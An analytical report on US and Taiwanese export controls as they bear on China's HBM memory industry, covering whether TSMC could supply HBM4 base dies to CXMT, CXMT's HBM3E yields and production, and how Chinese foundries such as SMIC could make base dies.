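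The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Micron and Taiwan's MediaTek. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or a listed partner country, and give the foundry information that it passes to the bureau every quarter. Since 13 April 2026 they must also have applied for full approval, and their authorized status is temporary and ends 180 days after they apply. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot obtain either status, so CXMT cannot vouch for its own design.

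The basic transistor limit is 30 billion per package. For packages without HBM, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The text gives no separate figure for 2028. The limit stays at 30 billion for packages with HBM, presumably because a large logic chip with HBM beside it is very likely to be an AI processor. Only logic dies that the rule covers count towards the total, so the DRAM core dies do not.

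### A 12-nanometre base die for CXMT

Suppose CXMT designs a base die, TSMC makes it in Taiwan on the N12 process, and CXMT stacks its own core dies on top in China. The die stores no data, so CXMT could hardly argue that it is memory rather than logic. N12 uses non-planar transistors, so the presumption applies.

TSMC would need a licence to supply the base die to CXMT, even if the die does no arithmetic, because no company in this arrangement meets the rule's conditions for avoiding one. CXMT is not eligible to vouch for the design, and TSMC does not package the die. CXMT's stacking plant is not an approved packaging company and cannot become one because it is Chinese. Making the die at TSMC's plant in Nanjing would not remove the licence requirement, because the rule also covers transfers within China.

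The number of transistors would not be an obstacle if the HBM stack counted as the finished package. A foundry may estimate the number by multiplying the die's area by the density of the process. A die of 140.8 square millimetres would have 4.2 to 4.9 billion transistors on a 12-nanometre-class process, which typically fits roughly 30 to 35 million per square millimetre. To reach the limit, the die would need 213 million per square millimetre, close to the density of 3-nanometre processes.

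TSMC could therefore overcome the presumption if it, or an approved company such as Taiwan's ASE, stacked CXMT's core dies in Taiwan. But the product would then be a finished HBM4 stack, and sending that to China would still require a licence, this time under entry 3A090.c.

The rule does not specify which package counts as final for a die that goes first into a memory stack and then into an accelerator. If the accelerator is the final package, eight base dies alone would total 34 to 39 billion transistors by the area method. Foundries may instead count transistors from the layout file, which would give a much lower figure for a base die with a lot of empty space. The accelerator's processor would still add many billions.

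TSMC could apply for a licence. The bureau now reviews applications for some processors case by case, but even if it did the same here, the condition linking shipments to China with US sales would rule out a die made only for CXMT. To grant the licence, the bureau would have to make an exception and knowingly help a Chinese company make the memory that 3A090.c is meant to keep out of China.

### Another designer or an older process

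The designer's route to overcoming the presumption depends on who designed the chip, not who buys it. If MediaTek designed a 12-nanometre base die for CXMT, it could truthfully state that the die's computing performance was far below the limits, and the presumption would be overcome. Since a bare base die is probably not HBM under 3A090.c either, TSMC might then need no licence for the die itself. Zakaria's legal claim would be right in this case.

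Ordering through a designer such as MediaTek would be awkward. A base die has to match the positions of the TSVs in the core dies, so CXMT would have to share much of the design work, and the bureau could argue that CXMT was really the designer. MediaTek would also risk its new partnership with Nvidia and its approved status, which the bureau can suspend or revoke. If CXMT used an authorized designer instead, TSMC would have to submit a vetting form stating whether any other party to the transaction is located or headquartered in China. If so, TSMC would have to resolve the concern before going ahead. It would then report the product and the number sold to the bureau each quarter.

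The presumption does not apply to a die made on TSMC's 28- or 22-nanometre process, because both processes use planar transistors and are older than the 16/14-nanometre generation. The transistor limits would not matter even if CXMT designed the die itself and stacked it in China.

Such a die would be slower than one made on N12, or use more power at the same speed, but it would still have the wiring of a logic process. SMIC, China's largest foundry, also makes 28-nanometre chips, so buying a planar die from TSMC would not give CXMT access to a class of process that China lacks, though it might save time or improve the yield.

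| Base die | Effect of the foundry rule | Remaining US licence requirement for TSMC |
|---|---|---|
| 12 nm, CXMT's design, stacked in China | Presumption stands | Licence for the die |
| 12 nm, CXMT's design, stacked by TSMC in Taiwan | TSMC can overcome the presumption | Licence for the finished HBM |
| 12 nm, approved designer, stacked in China | Designer can overcome the presumption | Possibly none for the die, but limits on help from US citizens |
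| 28 nm planar, stacked in China | No presumption | The same |

### Help for an advanced memory factory

The US rules on advanced chip production in China still apply to the cases in the last two rows of the table. A CXMT plant that makes HBM4 core dies would almost certainly count as an advanced facility because of the number of TSVs in each die.

The licence requirement for US-controlled goods sent to such a facility probably does not apply to a planar die made in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule for these facilities covers chipmaking equipment but not chips. A die from TSMC's Arizona fabs or from Intel's would be a US export, so the supplier would need a licence whichever process it used.

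A separate rule restricts "US persons", meaning US companies as well as US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world. They need a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even when the goods involved are otherwise outside US export law. Without a licence, TSMC would have to keep its American subsidiaries and any employee who is a US person away from the order. CXMT might argue that stacking is packaging, not chip production. The rule on connected buildings would weaken that argument if CXMT's stacking plant were joined to its core-die plant.

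### CXMT on the US lists

CXMT is not on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that exporters may supply only with a licence. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration had held off adding CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. By then the department had published no additions since October 2025, its longest pause in more than a decade (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). On 12 November Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to bar CXMT from the US market and deny it American technology.

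The department resumed listings twelve days later but did not list CXMT. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand that officials suspected of diverting AI chips to China.

An ordinary listing covers only goods already under US jurisdiction, which probably excludes a planar base die made in Taiwan. To cover the die, the department would have to add footnote 4, which extends the licence requirement to many foreign products made with US technology. In October 2023 it did this for 13 Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing. Footnote 5, which it uses for companies that support advanced chip production, applies to foreign-made equipment and would not cover the die.

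CXMT's lawsuit concerns a different list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military. The list can restrict government contracts and damage a company's reputation, but it does not control exports. According to CXMT's complaint, as reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026), the Pentagon listed the company in January 2025, published a notice of its removal in February 2026, withdrew the notice the same day, and listed it again in June. CXMT sued on 28 August in the federal district court in Washington, arguing that the decision was arbitrary and lacked evidence, and that its chips are made for civilian use.

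CXMT has some chance of winning its lawsuit against the Pentagon. ChinaTechNews' *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) reports that Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, said recent rulings in other Chinese companies' cases suggested that judges were willing to examine the government's evidence. Shi expects the case to test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or its state-asset regulator are enough to make a company military-linked. A victory might make CXMT a less embarrassing customer for TSMC, but it would not change the foundry rule or the HBM controls.

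### What happened with Sophgo

TSMC has already had trouble with a Chinese customer's order. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US restrictions took effect. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator and found a die from TSMC. TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. Reuters reported that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and that TSMC had stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei. In their statements, the companies did not explain how the die had reached Huawei.

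Reuters reported that in November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain AI chips of 7 nanometres and below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List and, at about the same time, issued the foundry rule. Explaining the rule, the bureau wrote that the risk of designers misrepresenting their chips was "not hypothetical" and mentioned intermediaries and shell companies.

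The case gave TSMC reason to distrust customers' assurances, especially those from China. But the method would be harder to repeat with base dies. A processor die can pass for a product with many possible buyers, but TSMC's engineers would recognise a base die by its thousands of TSVs and its HBM interface. They would quickly suspect who wanted it, because very few companies could stack memory on it. CXMT would more likely have to order openly, which would let TSMC refuse before making anything.

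It is less certain that the government is willing to enforce the rule. *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a member of the US House of Representatives called for its enforcement in August 2026. This suggests that at least one member of Congress doubts the Commerce Department is checking foundries' customers closely. Lax enforcement would help a buyer that hides its identity more than a known company like CXMT.

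### Taiwan's export controls

Taiwan has its own permit system for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and it keeps a list of foreign organisations that Taiwanese companies may supply with these goods only with government approval. It added Huawei and SMIC to the list in June 2025. The government could add CXMT in the same way if it wanted to review or block an order for base dies.

Taiwan also protects certain technologies as essential to national security, including manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below. The protection mainly covers know-how. TSMC can sell a finished 12-nanometre chip without teaching the customer how to make one, so an order for dies would not normally conflict with the protection. Long visits by CXMT's engineers or detailed exchanges about the process might.

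Taiwan can extend its controls quickly. In September 2025 it announced that exporters would need prior approval to send many kinds of ordinary chips to South Africa, because of a dispute over its representative office there, and suspended the measure within days. It would likewise have little difficulty stopping a base-die order for a Chinese HBM maker. It may never need to, because the US rule and TSMC's own caution make such an order unlikely to reach the export stage.

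### Law and company choice

US law is the barrier to CXMT ordering a 12-nanometre die of its own design from TSMC, so Zakaria's account gives too much weight to TSMC's attitude in that case. The law leaves some room for CXMT to order a planar die, or a 12-nanometre die from an approved designer, and whether to accept such an order is largely TSMC's decision.

TSMC has strong commercial reasons to refuse. Base dies for a million accelerators would take about 0.13% of its annual capacity, and CXMT's first orders would probably be much smaller. TSMC would be risking its relations with the US government and its place on the bureau's list of approved packaging companies for a small gain. SK hynix and Micron, TSMC's current and future customers for base dies, compete with CXMT and would object to the sale. Samsung's foundry is even less likely to supply CXMT because Samsung sells HBM itself.

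The US government could easily close the remaining gaps. The January 2025 rule confirms that the bureau can notify an individual company that particular foreign-made goods fall under a foreign direct product rule. Officials can give the notice orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days. To cover planar base dies permanently, the bureau could add base dies to entry 3A090.c.

The Commerce Department could loosen the law just as quickly, by granting a licence or withdrawing the foundry rule without Congress. But a licence would only allow TSMC to accept the order. TSMC would be committing engineers to a product that the same administration or the next could forbid again, and CXMT would be designing its HBM4 around a die whose supply could stop at any time. CXMT therefore has good reason to develop a Chinese source even if Washington allows the purchase.

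## CXMT's HBM3 and HBM3E

CXMT has not yet reached the HBM generation for which it would want a foundry-made base die. By early December 2026, several Chinese chip designers were testing its HBM3E, and the company was at or near the start of limited production. Most of the HBM it makes does not work, probably because of problems with the core dies and the stacking rather than the base die.

### Targets met early and late

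| Generation | Reported target | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | Mass production in 2026 | Reported about two years early, but in small volume |
| HBM3 | Mass production in the first half of 2026 | Missed, with only samples reported by July |
| HBM3E | Development finished in 2027 | Small-scale output reported in August 2026, with performance closer to HBM3 |

Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a 2024 claim from DIGITIMES that CXMT had started mass production of HBM2, but did not treat it as confirmed. If CXMT did start then, it sold very little. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) concludes from the company's filings that ordinary memory for computers and phones brought in about 99% of its 2025 revenue of $8.6 billion. That leaves at most about $86 million for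 HBM and everything else.

In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei and its partners. It said that mass production would follow in 2026 and that CXMT would finish developing HBM3E in 2027. The article relied on unnamed sources and repeated claims that CXMT's yield was only narrowly behind Samsung's. Nothing published since supports those claims.

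CXMT's HBM3 schedule had slipped by spring 2026. *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that CXMT had placed no orders for mass production and had only enough supplies for sample runs. An industry source told ZDNet Korea that mass production within the year looked unlikely. Suppliers can see whether orders arrive, so the claim about orders deserves more weight than a general opinion about CXMT's progress. *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026* (Tsai) reported the same delay in April, but it also relied on Korean media, so the two articles may share a source. In May, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) reported that HBM3 mass production was planned for 2027, and in July Edaily still placed CXMT at the sample stage.

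CXMT may have decided that HBM3 was no longer worth mass-producing. Wang and colleagues wrote in June that CXMT was increasingly likely to skip to HBM3E, because customers would want something better than HBM3 by 2027. A Korean brokerage note from July, *HBM 기술 개발 현황과 기업 History* (2026), makes the same prediction, but it also gives the same factory capacity estimates, so it is probably not independent support.

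### The reports of August and October 2026

On 31 August The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. The story, which Reuters summarised in The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*, cited two people familiar with the matter. Alibaba's chip subsidiary T-Head and the Beijing designer Cambricon were among the companies testing the memory, and could use it in products in 2027 if the tests went well. CXMT planned to expand production that year. None of the three companies was immediately available for comment.

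Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* called this risk production, which means making chips before the process and product have passed all their tests. The specifications of CXMT's HBM3E were unknown, and the final product could differ from these early stacks.

Reuters published more detail on 28 October, again from two anonymous people. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, recounts that they put CXMT's HBM3E yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an update meant to improve the yield. One of them said limited production would begin within two months. One also said that in tests the memory performed closer to SK hynix's HBM3 than to SK hynix's HBM3E.

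The HBM3 standard specifies 6.4 gigabits per second per pin, or 819 gigabytes per second per stack. The fastest HBM3E reaches 1,229. If the source meant bandwidth, "closer to HBM3" would mean below the midpoint of about 1,024 gigabytes per second. CXMT's HBM3E would then be roughly the product it had promised for 2026 as HBM3.

The yield figure comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters' two sources may be the same people who spoke to The Information. The figure agrees with an earlier estimate by named analysts. In June, Wang and colleagues modelled CXMT's 8-high HBM3 with a yield of about 35% for the core dies and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall. They did not measure these yields, and they expected HBM3E to do worse. Their estimate makes a yield of 20% to 30% plausible, but only CXMT and perhaps its closest customers can know the actual yield.

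### Whether production has begun

The October report that CXMT plans to start production in late 2026 seems to conflict with the August report that it had already started. The simplest explanation is that the August output was for testing and the later production would be for sale.

EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (2026), dated 7 December, says limited production is under way. It cites no source and repeats the yields from October, so it is weak evidence that anything has changed. The two-month period Reuters reported ends on 28 December. On 25 November, Downing (2026) wrote in *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet, although Huawei was shipping HBM from a source it did not name.

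CXMT is very likely making HBM3E on a small scale, because several designers have samples. It may have started limited production for sale, but no company has confirmed this.

CXMT's own documents help little here. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, takes the prospectus for CXMT's share offering as a sign that the company is putting ordinary memory first. CXMT planned to spend 20.5 billion yuan on production lines and DRAM upgrades and 9 billion yuan on longer-term DRAM research, and according to Wang and colleagues the prospectus does not mention HBM. The prospectus shows what CXMT has promised investors, but the company can easily pay for HBM without their money. Its net profit in the first quarter of 2026 alone was $4.8 billion, more than the $4.1 billion it meant to raise. Upgraded DRAM lines can also make HBM core dies, and a company worried about US sanctions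 has a reason not to mention HBM in its prospectus.

### Materials used per good stack

If the reported yield covers the whole process, the number of core dies that CXMT has to start for each good stack is:

core dies started = core dies in the stack ÷ overall yield

| Overall yield | Core dies started per good 8-high stack | Per good 12-high stack | Compared with SK hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, SK hynix | 11.4 | 17.1 | 1 |
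| 30%, CXMT's upper figure | 26.7 | 40 | 2.3 times |
| 24.5%, Wang and colleagues' model | 32.7 | 49 | 2.9 times |
| 20%, CXMT's lower figure | 40 | 60 | 3.5 times |

Popa does not specify whether the yield refers to core dies, finished stacks or both together. If it covered only stacking, CXMT would waste many more dies. With a core-die yield of 35% and a stacking yield of 25%, it would have to start 91 core dies to get one good 8-high stack.

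These yields make HBM expensive for CXMT, but it could still make a lot. At 446 dies per wafer, the figure used above for SK hynix's HBM4, an overall yield of 24.5% gives about 14 good 8-high stacks per wafer, and 70% gives 39. CXMT's dies may be smaller, in which case it would get more. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to have about 30,000 wafers a month available for HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a year earlier. If it used all of them at a 24.5% yield, it would make about 410,000 stacks a month, enough for 51,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. At that rate, it would take 32 months to match the 13 million foreign stacks that SemiAnalysis believes China stockpiled.

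Actual output is probably far lower, since both the August and October reports describe small or limited production. Capacity estimates also vary widely. Digital Today reported a plan to switch 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, twice Wang and colleagues' figure and about a fifth of CXMT's total.

CXMT has a strong commercial reason to hold back on HBM. According to Wang and colleagues, ordinary DRAM has a higher margin and yields far more bits per wafer. In the first quarter of 2026, when memory was scarce everywhere, CXMT's operating margin was about 70% with almost no HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to push its HBM capacity to 55,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028, which would be 12% of the world's HBM wafers.

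Chinese accelerator companies would probably accept a high price. Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual, so CXMT could use two or three times as much material as SK hynix and still compete. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. Wang and colleagues think these companies would still prefer foreign HBM3 or HBM3E where they can get it, so CXMT's sales depend partly on how well the US controls work.

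### What limits the core dies

CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process it calls G4, roughly equivalent to the 1z generation at other memory makers. That generation is good enough for HBM3. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* identified a 1z die in the HBM3 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper, a product for AI data centres.

HBM3E is harder to make than HBM3. SK hynix builds it with 1b core dies, two generations after 1z. CXMT's next process, G5, corresponds to 1a, the generation between them. Micron made its 1a-class memory without EUV, so CXMT can in principle do the same, though Wang and colleagues expect this to make manufacturing harder and reduce yields. CXMT has not disclosed which process it uses for HBM3E. If it is G4, the older process could explain much of the gap in performance.

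Part of the difficulty is in the transistors that surround the memory cells and move data in and out of them. As these transistors shrink, the insulating layer in each one becomes so thin that current leaks through it. Memory makers solved this with high-κ metal gates (HKMG), which use different materials for the insulator and the electrode above it. Zakaria notes that they adopted HKMG at around the 1z generation, and that CXMT has reportedly struggled with it. The standard method for making HKMG in logic chips can't be used unchanged, because memory cells on the same wafer cannot withstand as much heat. HKMG matters a good deal for HBM, since it helped SK hynix raise speed by 33% and cut power use by 21%. Zakaria expects CXMT to solve the problem with practice, since China can make most of the equipment needed.

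Core dies for HBM also have much lower yields than ordinary memory. China Electronics News put the yield of CXMT's 17-nanometre DRAM at 80%, and DIGITIMES reported more than 80% for its DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. Wang and colleagues estimate 35% for HBM core dies and attribute the gap to larger dies and stricter requirements. Size alone is unlikely to explain it. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, doubling a die's area squares its yield, so 80% would fall to 64%. If both estimates are right, most of the remaining loss must come from the stricter speed and power requirements and from making the TSVs.

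The equipment for etching TSVs probably isn't holding CXMT back. The United States controls its export, but Zakaria points out that the Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell machines for the same job. AMEC advertises that its machines can etch holes as narrow as 1 micrometre, while current HBM needs holes of 3 to 5 micrometres. The 1 micrometre figure is AMEC's own specification, and the machines may be slower or less consistent in mass production.

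### Stacking and bonding

Wang and colleagues call stacking the major obstacle to CXMT's HBM. The dies can crack, warp or bond badly, and heat puts stress on all of them. But their own yield figures suggest that core-die yield is at least as big an obstacle. CXMT would lose 65% of its core dies before stacking, compared with 30% of its stacks. Raising the stacking yield from 70% to 90% would lift the overall yield to about 32%, while doubling the core-die yield from 35% to 70% would lift it to 49%.

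Stacking reduces yield more as stacks grow taller. A stacking yield of 70% for an 8-high stack with eight bonds means that each bond succeeds 95.6% of the time. At that rate, only 59% of 12-high stacks would be bonded successfully, and with a core-die yield of 35% the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The lower end of Reuters' range would fit a 12-high product and the upper end an 8-high one, though the sources did not give the height.

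It is also unclear how CXMT joins the dies in its stacks. DIGITIMES's *CXMT adopts SK Hynix's MR-MUF tech to close China's HBM gap* reported in November 2025 that CXMT would use MR-MUF, SK hynix's method of melting all the solder joints at once, for HBM3. Wang and colleagues consider this unsettled and think CXMT may instead be using Samsung and Micron's method, which presses the dies together one at a time with a film between them.

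MR-MUF is faster and removes heat better, but it is worse at keeping thin dies flat. It also needs a moulding compound adapted to the maker's own process. SK hynix developed its compound over years with the Japanese company NAMICS, which supplies it exclusively. CXMT's supplier may be the Chinese company Huahai Chengke, but Zakaria could not confirm this.

Export controls did not cover the bonding machines when Zakaria wrote in late 2025, so CXMT could buy good ones and mainly lacked experience. If it chooses new Chinese machines instead, its yield may improve more slowly, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* warned. Zakaria also cited experts who doubted that CXMT's HBM3 yield would pass 40% before the second half of 2026. Reuters' figures from October suggest the experts were, if anything, too optimistic.

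### The base die at these generations

CXMT can make the base dies for HBM3 and HBM3E itself on a DRAM process, as the established memory makers did, according to TrendForce's *Memory Giants Diverge on HBM Base Die* (2025). Zakaria likewise expects the base die to become a serious problem for CXMT only at HBM4.

Base dies also account for little of the waste. At Wang and colleagues' yields, CXMT needs about 33 core dies but only 1.4 working base dies for each good 8-high stack. If half of its base dies failed, it would still need to make fewer than three per good stack.

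A poor base die could still be one reason why CXMT's HBM3E is slow, because all data leave the stack through it. If CXMT makes the base die on its own DRAM process, its trouble with HKMG would affect that die as well as the core dies. No published test shows how much of the slowness comes from each. But SK hynix reached HBM3E speeds with a base die made on a DRAM process, so CXMT could increase its speeds a great deal without a foundry.

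DIGITIMES wrote in October 2025 that CXMT had reportedly transferred its base-die technology to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip, a foundry backed by the Hefei authorities and the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. The article does not identify its source, and neither CXMT nor Nexchip appears to have confirmed the transfer.

The report is plausible in some ways. Like Nexchip, CXMT is based in Hefei, and the city's government is one of its main backers. Nexchip makes chips on 150- to 40-nanometre processes and has developed a 28-nanometre logic process, which may be adequate for a 1,024-bit base die.

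The stated motive makes less sense. According to DIGITIMES, the transfer was meant to expand CXMT's wafer output and speed up its DRAM production growth. But an 8-high stack has only one base die among its nine dies. If CXMT used 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, outsourcing the base dies would have freed at most about 550 wafers a month, or 0.2% of its capacity. Either the aim was something else, such as a better base die, or the technology was not for HBM base dies. The article is a translation, so the term may be wrong.

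According to an unsourced press report reposted in a forum, *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a different foundry, SMIC, is expected to make CXMT's HBM3 base die on a 28-nanometre process. The report puts the HBM yield at 10% to 20%. This evidence is too weak to establish who makes the die. If either report is right, CXMT already has some experience of fitting its core dies to a base die from a Chinese foundry, which would be useful for HBM4.

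## How China could make an HBM4 base die

A Chinese memory maker that cannot order HBM4 base dies from TSMC could make them on its own DRAM process or buy them from a Chinese foundry, most likely SMIC. No Chinese company has publicly shown a finished HBM4 base die, but SMIC should be able to produce a good enough one before CXMT has core dies that can make full use of it.

### A base die on CXMT's own process

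Zakaria suggests that CXMT could copy Micron and use a DRAM process for the base die, which would reduce bandwidth by about 10%. This fits the speeds he reported in late 2025, which were up to 9 gigabits per second per pin for Micron's HBM4 and 10 or more for SK hynix's and Samsung's. He thought Micron's claim of 11 for its samples was probably misleading.

Micron's claim looks more credible now. The company advertises more than 2.8 terabytes per second per stack, which requires about 11 gigabits per second on each pin. It has been shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin since March 2026, and Nvidia had asked its suppliers for more than 11 gigabits per second. Samsung's regular speed is 11.7, so Micron is about 6% behind, or 15% behind Samsung's maximum of 13. These are the companies' own figures, and some of the gap may come from the core dies rather than the base die, since Samsung uses a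 newer DRAM generation. Zakaria's 10% is therefore a reasonable estimate for Micron, and perhaps slightly too high. It may not apply to an ordinary DRAM process, though, because Micron says only that its base die uses "advanced CMOS".

CXMT would probably lose more than 10%. Zakaria assumes a base die made on the 1β generation, while CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process equivalent to 1z, two generations older. He expects CXMT to eventually reach 1β without EUV, because Micron did so by patterning the finest layers in several passes with older machines.

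The base die is easier to make than a core die in one way, because it has no memory cells to protect from heat. CXMT could therefore, in principle, make the base die's high-κ metal gates with the hotter process steps that logic foundries use.

The wider interface would also make up for slow transistors. If CXMT could run 2,048 pins at only 6.4 gigabits per second, the speed in the HBM3 standard, a stack would deliver 1,638 gigabytes per second, which is 80% of the bandwidth in the HBM4 standard and a third more than the fastest HBM3E. The harder problem is fitting that many wires into the few metal layers of a DRAM process. Micron has solved it, but there is no public evidence that CXMT has.

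CXMT has plenty of wafers for this route. Base dies would take only about 5% of its HBM wafers, assuming the yields that Wang and colleagues model for CXMT's HBM3 and a 90% base-die yield.

### A 14- or 12-nanometre die from a Chinese foundry

SK hynix supplies Nvidia with HBM4 built on TSMC's 12-nanometre base dies, which shows that such dies are good enough for HBM4. Zakaria also thinks a 12-nanometre die "can get the job done", but he describes it as the cheaper alternative to dies of 5 nanometres and below, which he expects customers such as Nvidia to prefer. A Chinese company with an equally good 12-nanometre die would not have to accept inferior HBM4 because of its base die.

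SMIC should be able to make the transistors, because it already mass-produces much denser chips that use the same kind of fin-shaped transistor. A 12-nanometre die from SMIC might still be slower than TSMC's, because two processes of the same class can differ in speed, power and wiring.

SMIC would also have to add TSVs, but other companies could help. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for TSVs and stacking, and that CXMT can still buy leading TSV equipment from Japanese suppliers. Splitting the work among several companies makes defects harder to trace, but it also means that restrictions on CXMT alone would not stop the work.

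No good public figure exists for SMIC's capacity or yield at 14 and 12 nanometres, but making the base dies would take few wafers. CXMT's expected HBM capacity would allow 410,000 stacks a month, which would require 585,000 good base dies because some stacks would fail. At 446 dies per wafer and a mediocre yield of 60%, SMIC would have to process about 2,200 wafers a month. HBM4 is harder to make, so CXMT would get fewer stacks from the same number of DRAM wafers and need fewer base dies.

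Other Chinese foundries are less obvious choices. Nexchip, which reportedly received base-die technology from CXMT, has developed processes only down to 28 nanometres. A 28-nanometre die would avoid the US restrictions on advanced logic production and might suit a slower HBM4. XMC, a foundry in Wuhan, is better placed to stack the memory than to make an advanced logic die.

US controls on tools and design software slow the 12-nanometre route but do not block it, and SMIC already makes chips at smaller nodes under those controls. It is less certain how long SMIC and CXMT would take to design a die together, add the TSVs and test it with real core dies. SK hynix and TSMC announced their agreement in 2024 and had HBM4 on the market in early 2026. A first attempt in China would probably take at least as long.

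### A 7- or 5-nanometre die without EUV

SMIC's most advanced process in mass production is N+3. TechInsights confirmed that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses it, and compared it with other companies' 5-nanometre processes. The research group Epoch AI estimates N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of TSMC's N3P. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise the density by about 20%. Without EUV, SMIC has to pattern the finest layers several times, which adds cost and makes errors more likely.

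A base die on N+3 would have room for a memory controller and other custom circuits. It could not match the density of TSMC's 3-nanometre dies for NVHBM, but it would not need to, because Huawei designs its own processors and can choose which circuits to put in the base die and which to leave on the processor.

The main objection is low yield. Zakaria describes SMIC's yield beyond 7 nanometres as "abysmal", and Patel and colleagues also call its 7-nanometre yields poor, which they attribute to an immature process, export controls and the large size of Huawei's processor dies. A base die is much smaller, so a defect is less likely to land on it. If defects fall randomly and half of all 400-square-millimetre dies work, about 78% of 141-square-millimetre dies made on the same process would work. Large areas of passive wiring could raise that further.

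Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The same lines make Huawei's phone processors and its Ascend accelerators, so base dies would have to compete with both for capacity.

### The cost in processors

The effect of this competition depends on the size of the dies. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910C has two compute dies, the chips that do the arithmetic, of about 665 square millimetres each, and that the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. Neither accelerator uses HBM4. The table shows what would happen if accelerators with compute dies of these sizes used HBM4 and SMIC made their base dies on the same process as their compute dies. It uses 140.8 square millimetres for a base die, the footprint of SK hynix's HBM4.

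| Accelerator | Area of compute dies (mm²) | Area of base dies (mm²) | Fall in accelerators from the same wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C size, eight stacks | 1,330 | 1,126 | 46% |
| 950 size, four stacks | 800 | 563 | 41% |
| 950 size, eight stacks | 800 | 1,126 | 58% |

The last column is the area of the base dies divided by the combined area of base and compute dies. Differences in yield change this share only a little. With yields of 50% for the 400-square-millimetre dies, 78% for the base dies and 70% for stacking, the fall in the second row is 39% instead of 41%.

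These losses occur only if both kinds of die need the same node and SMIC has no spare wafers. A 12-nanometre base die does not use 7-nanometre wafers. The two may still need the same lithography machines, because those that pattern 14-nanometre chips can often pattern 7-nanometre ones too, but a 12-nanometre wafer needs fewer passes through them than a 7-nanometre wafer does.

SMIC also seems to have spare wafers, at least for now. In their baseline forecast, Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei's accelerators would need at most 20,000 wafers a month and that memory would run short first. Base dies for CXMT's 410,000 stacks would take about 1,700 N+3 wafers a month at a 78% yield, less than 3% of the capacity they expected for 2026. If Huawei has more compute dies than memory to go with them, using wafers for base dies doesn't reduce the number of accelerators it can make. That would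 change only if CXMT's output grew enough to make processors the scarce part.

### Huawei's own HBM

Huawei already sells accelerators with memory under its own brand, which could suggest that China has solved the base-die problem. According to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced two kinds of memory for the Ascend 950 series in September 2025. HiBL 1.0 is cheaper and intended for recommendation systems and for prefill, the stage in which a language model processes the prompt. HiZQ 2.0 is faster and intended for training and for decode, the stage in which the model generates its answer.

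| Accelerator | Memory | Capacity and bandwidth | Probable source of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Older foreign HBM | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | Samsung and SK hynix |
| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0 | 128 GB, 1.6 TB/s | CXMT, and perhaps not HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | HiZQ 2.0 | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | CXMT and XMC, with some smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 960DT | Not announced by name | Not stated | Largely Samsung and SK hynix |

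The entry for the 910C is the best supported because it rests on TechInsights teardowns, which Bloomberg described in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). The information on the 950 series comes from Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei has not named the maker of either the core dies or the base dies.

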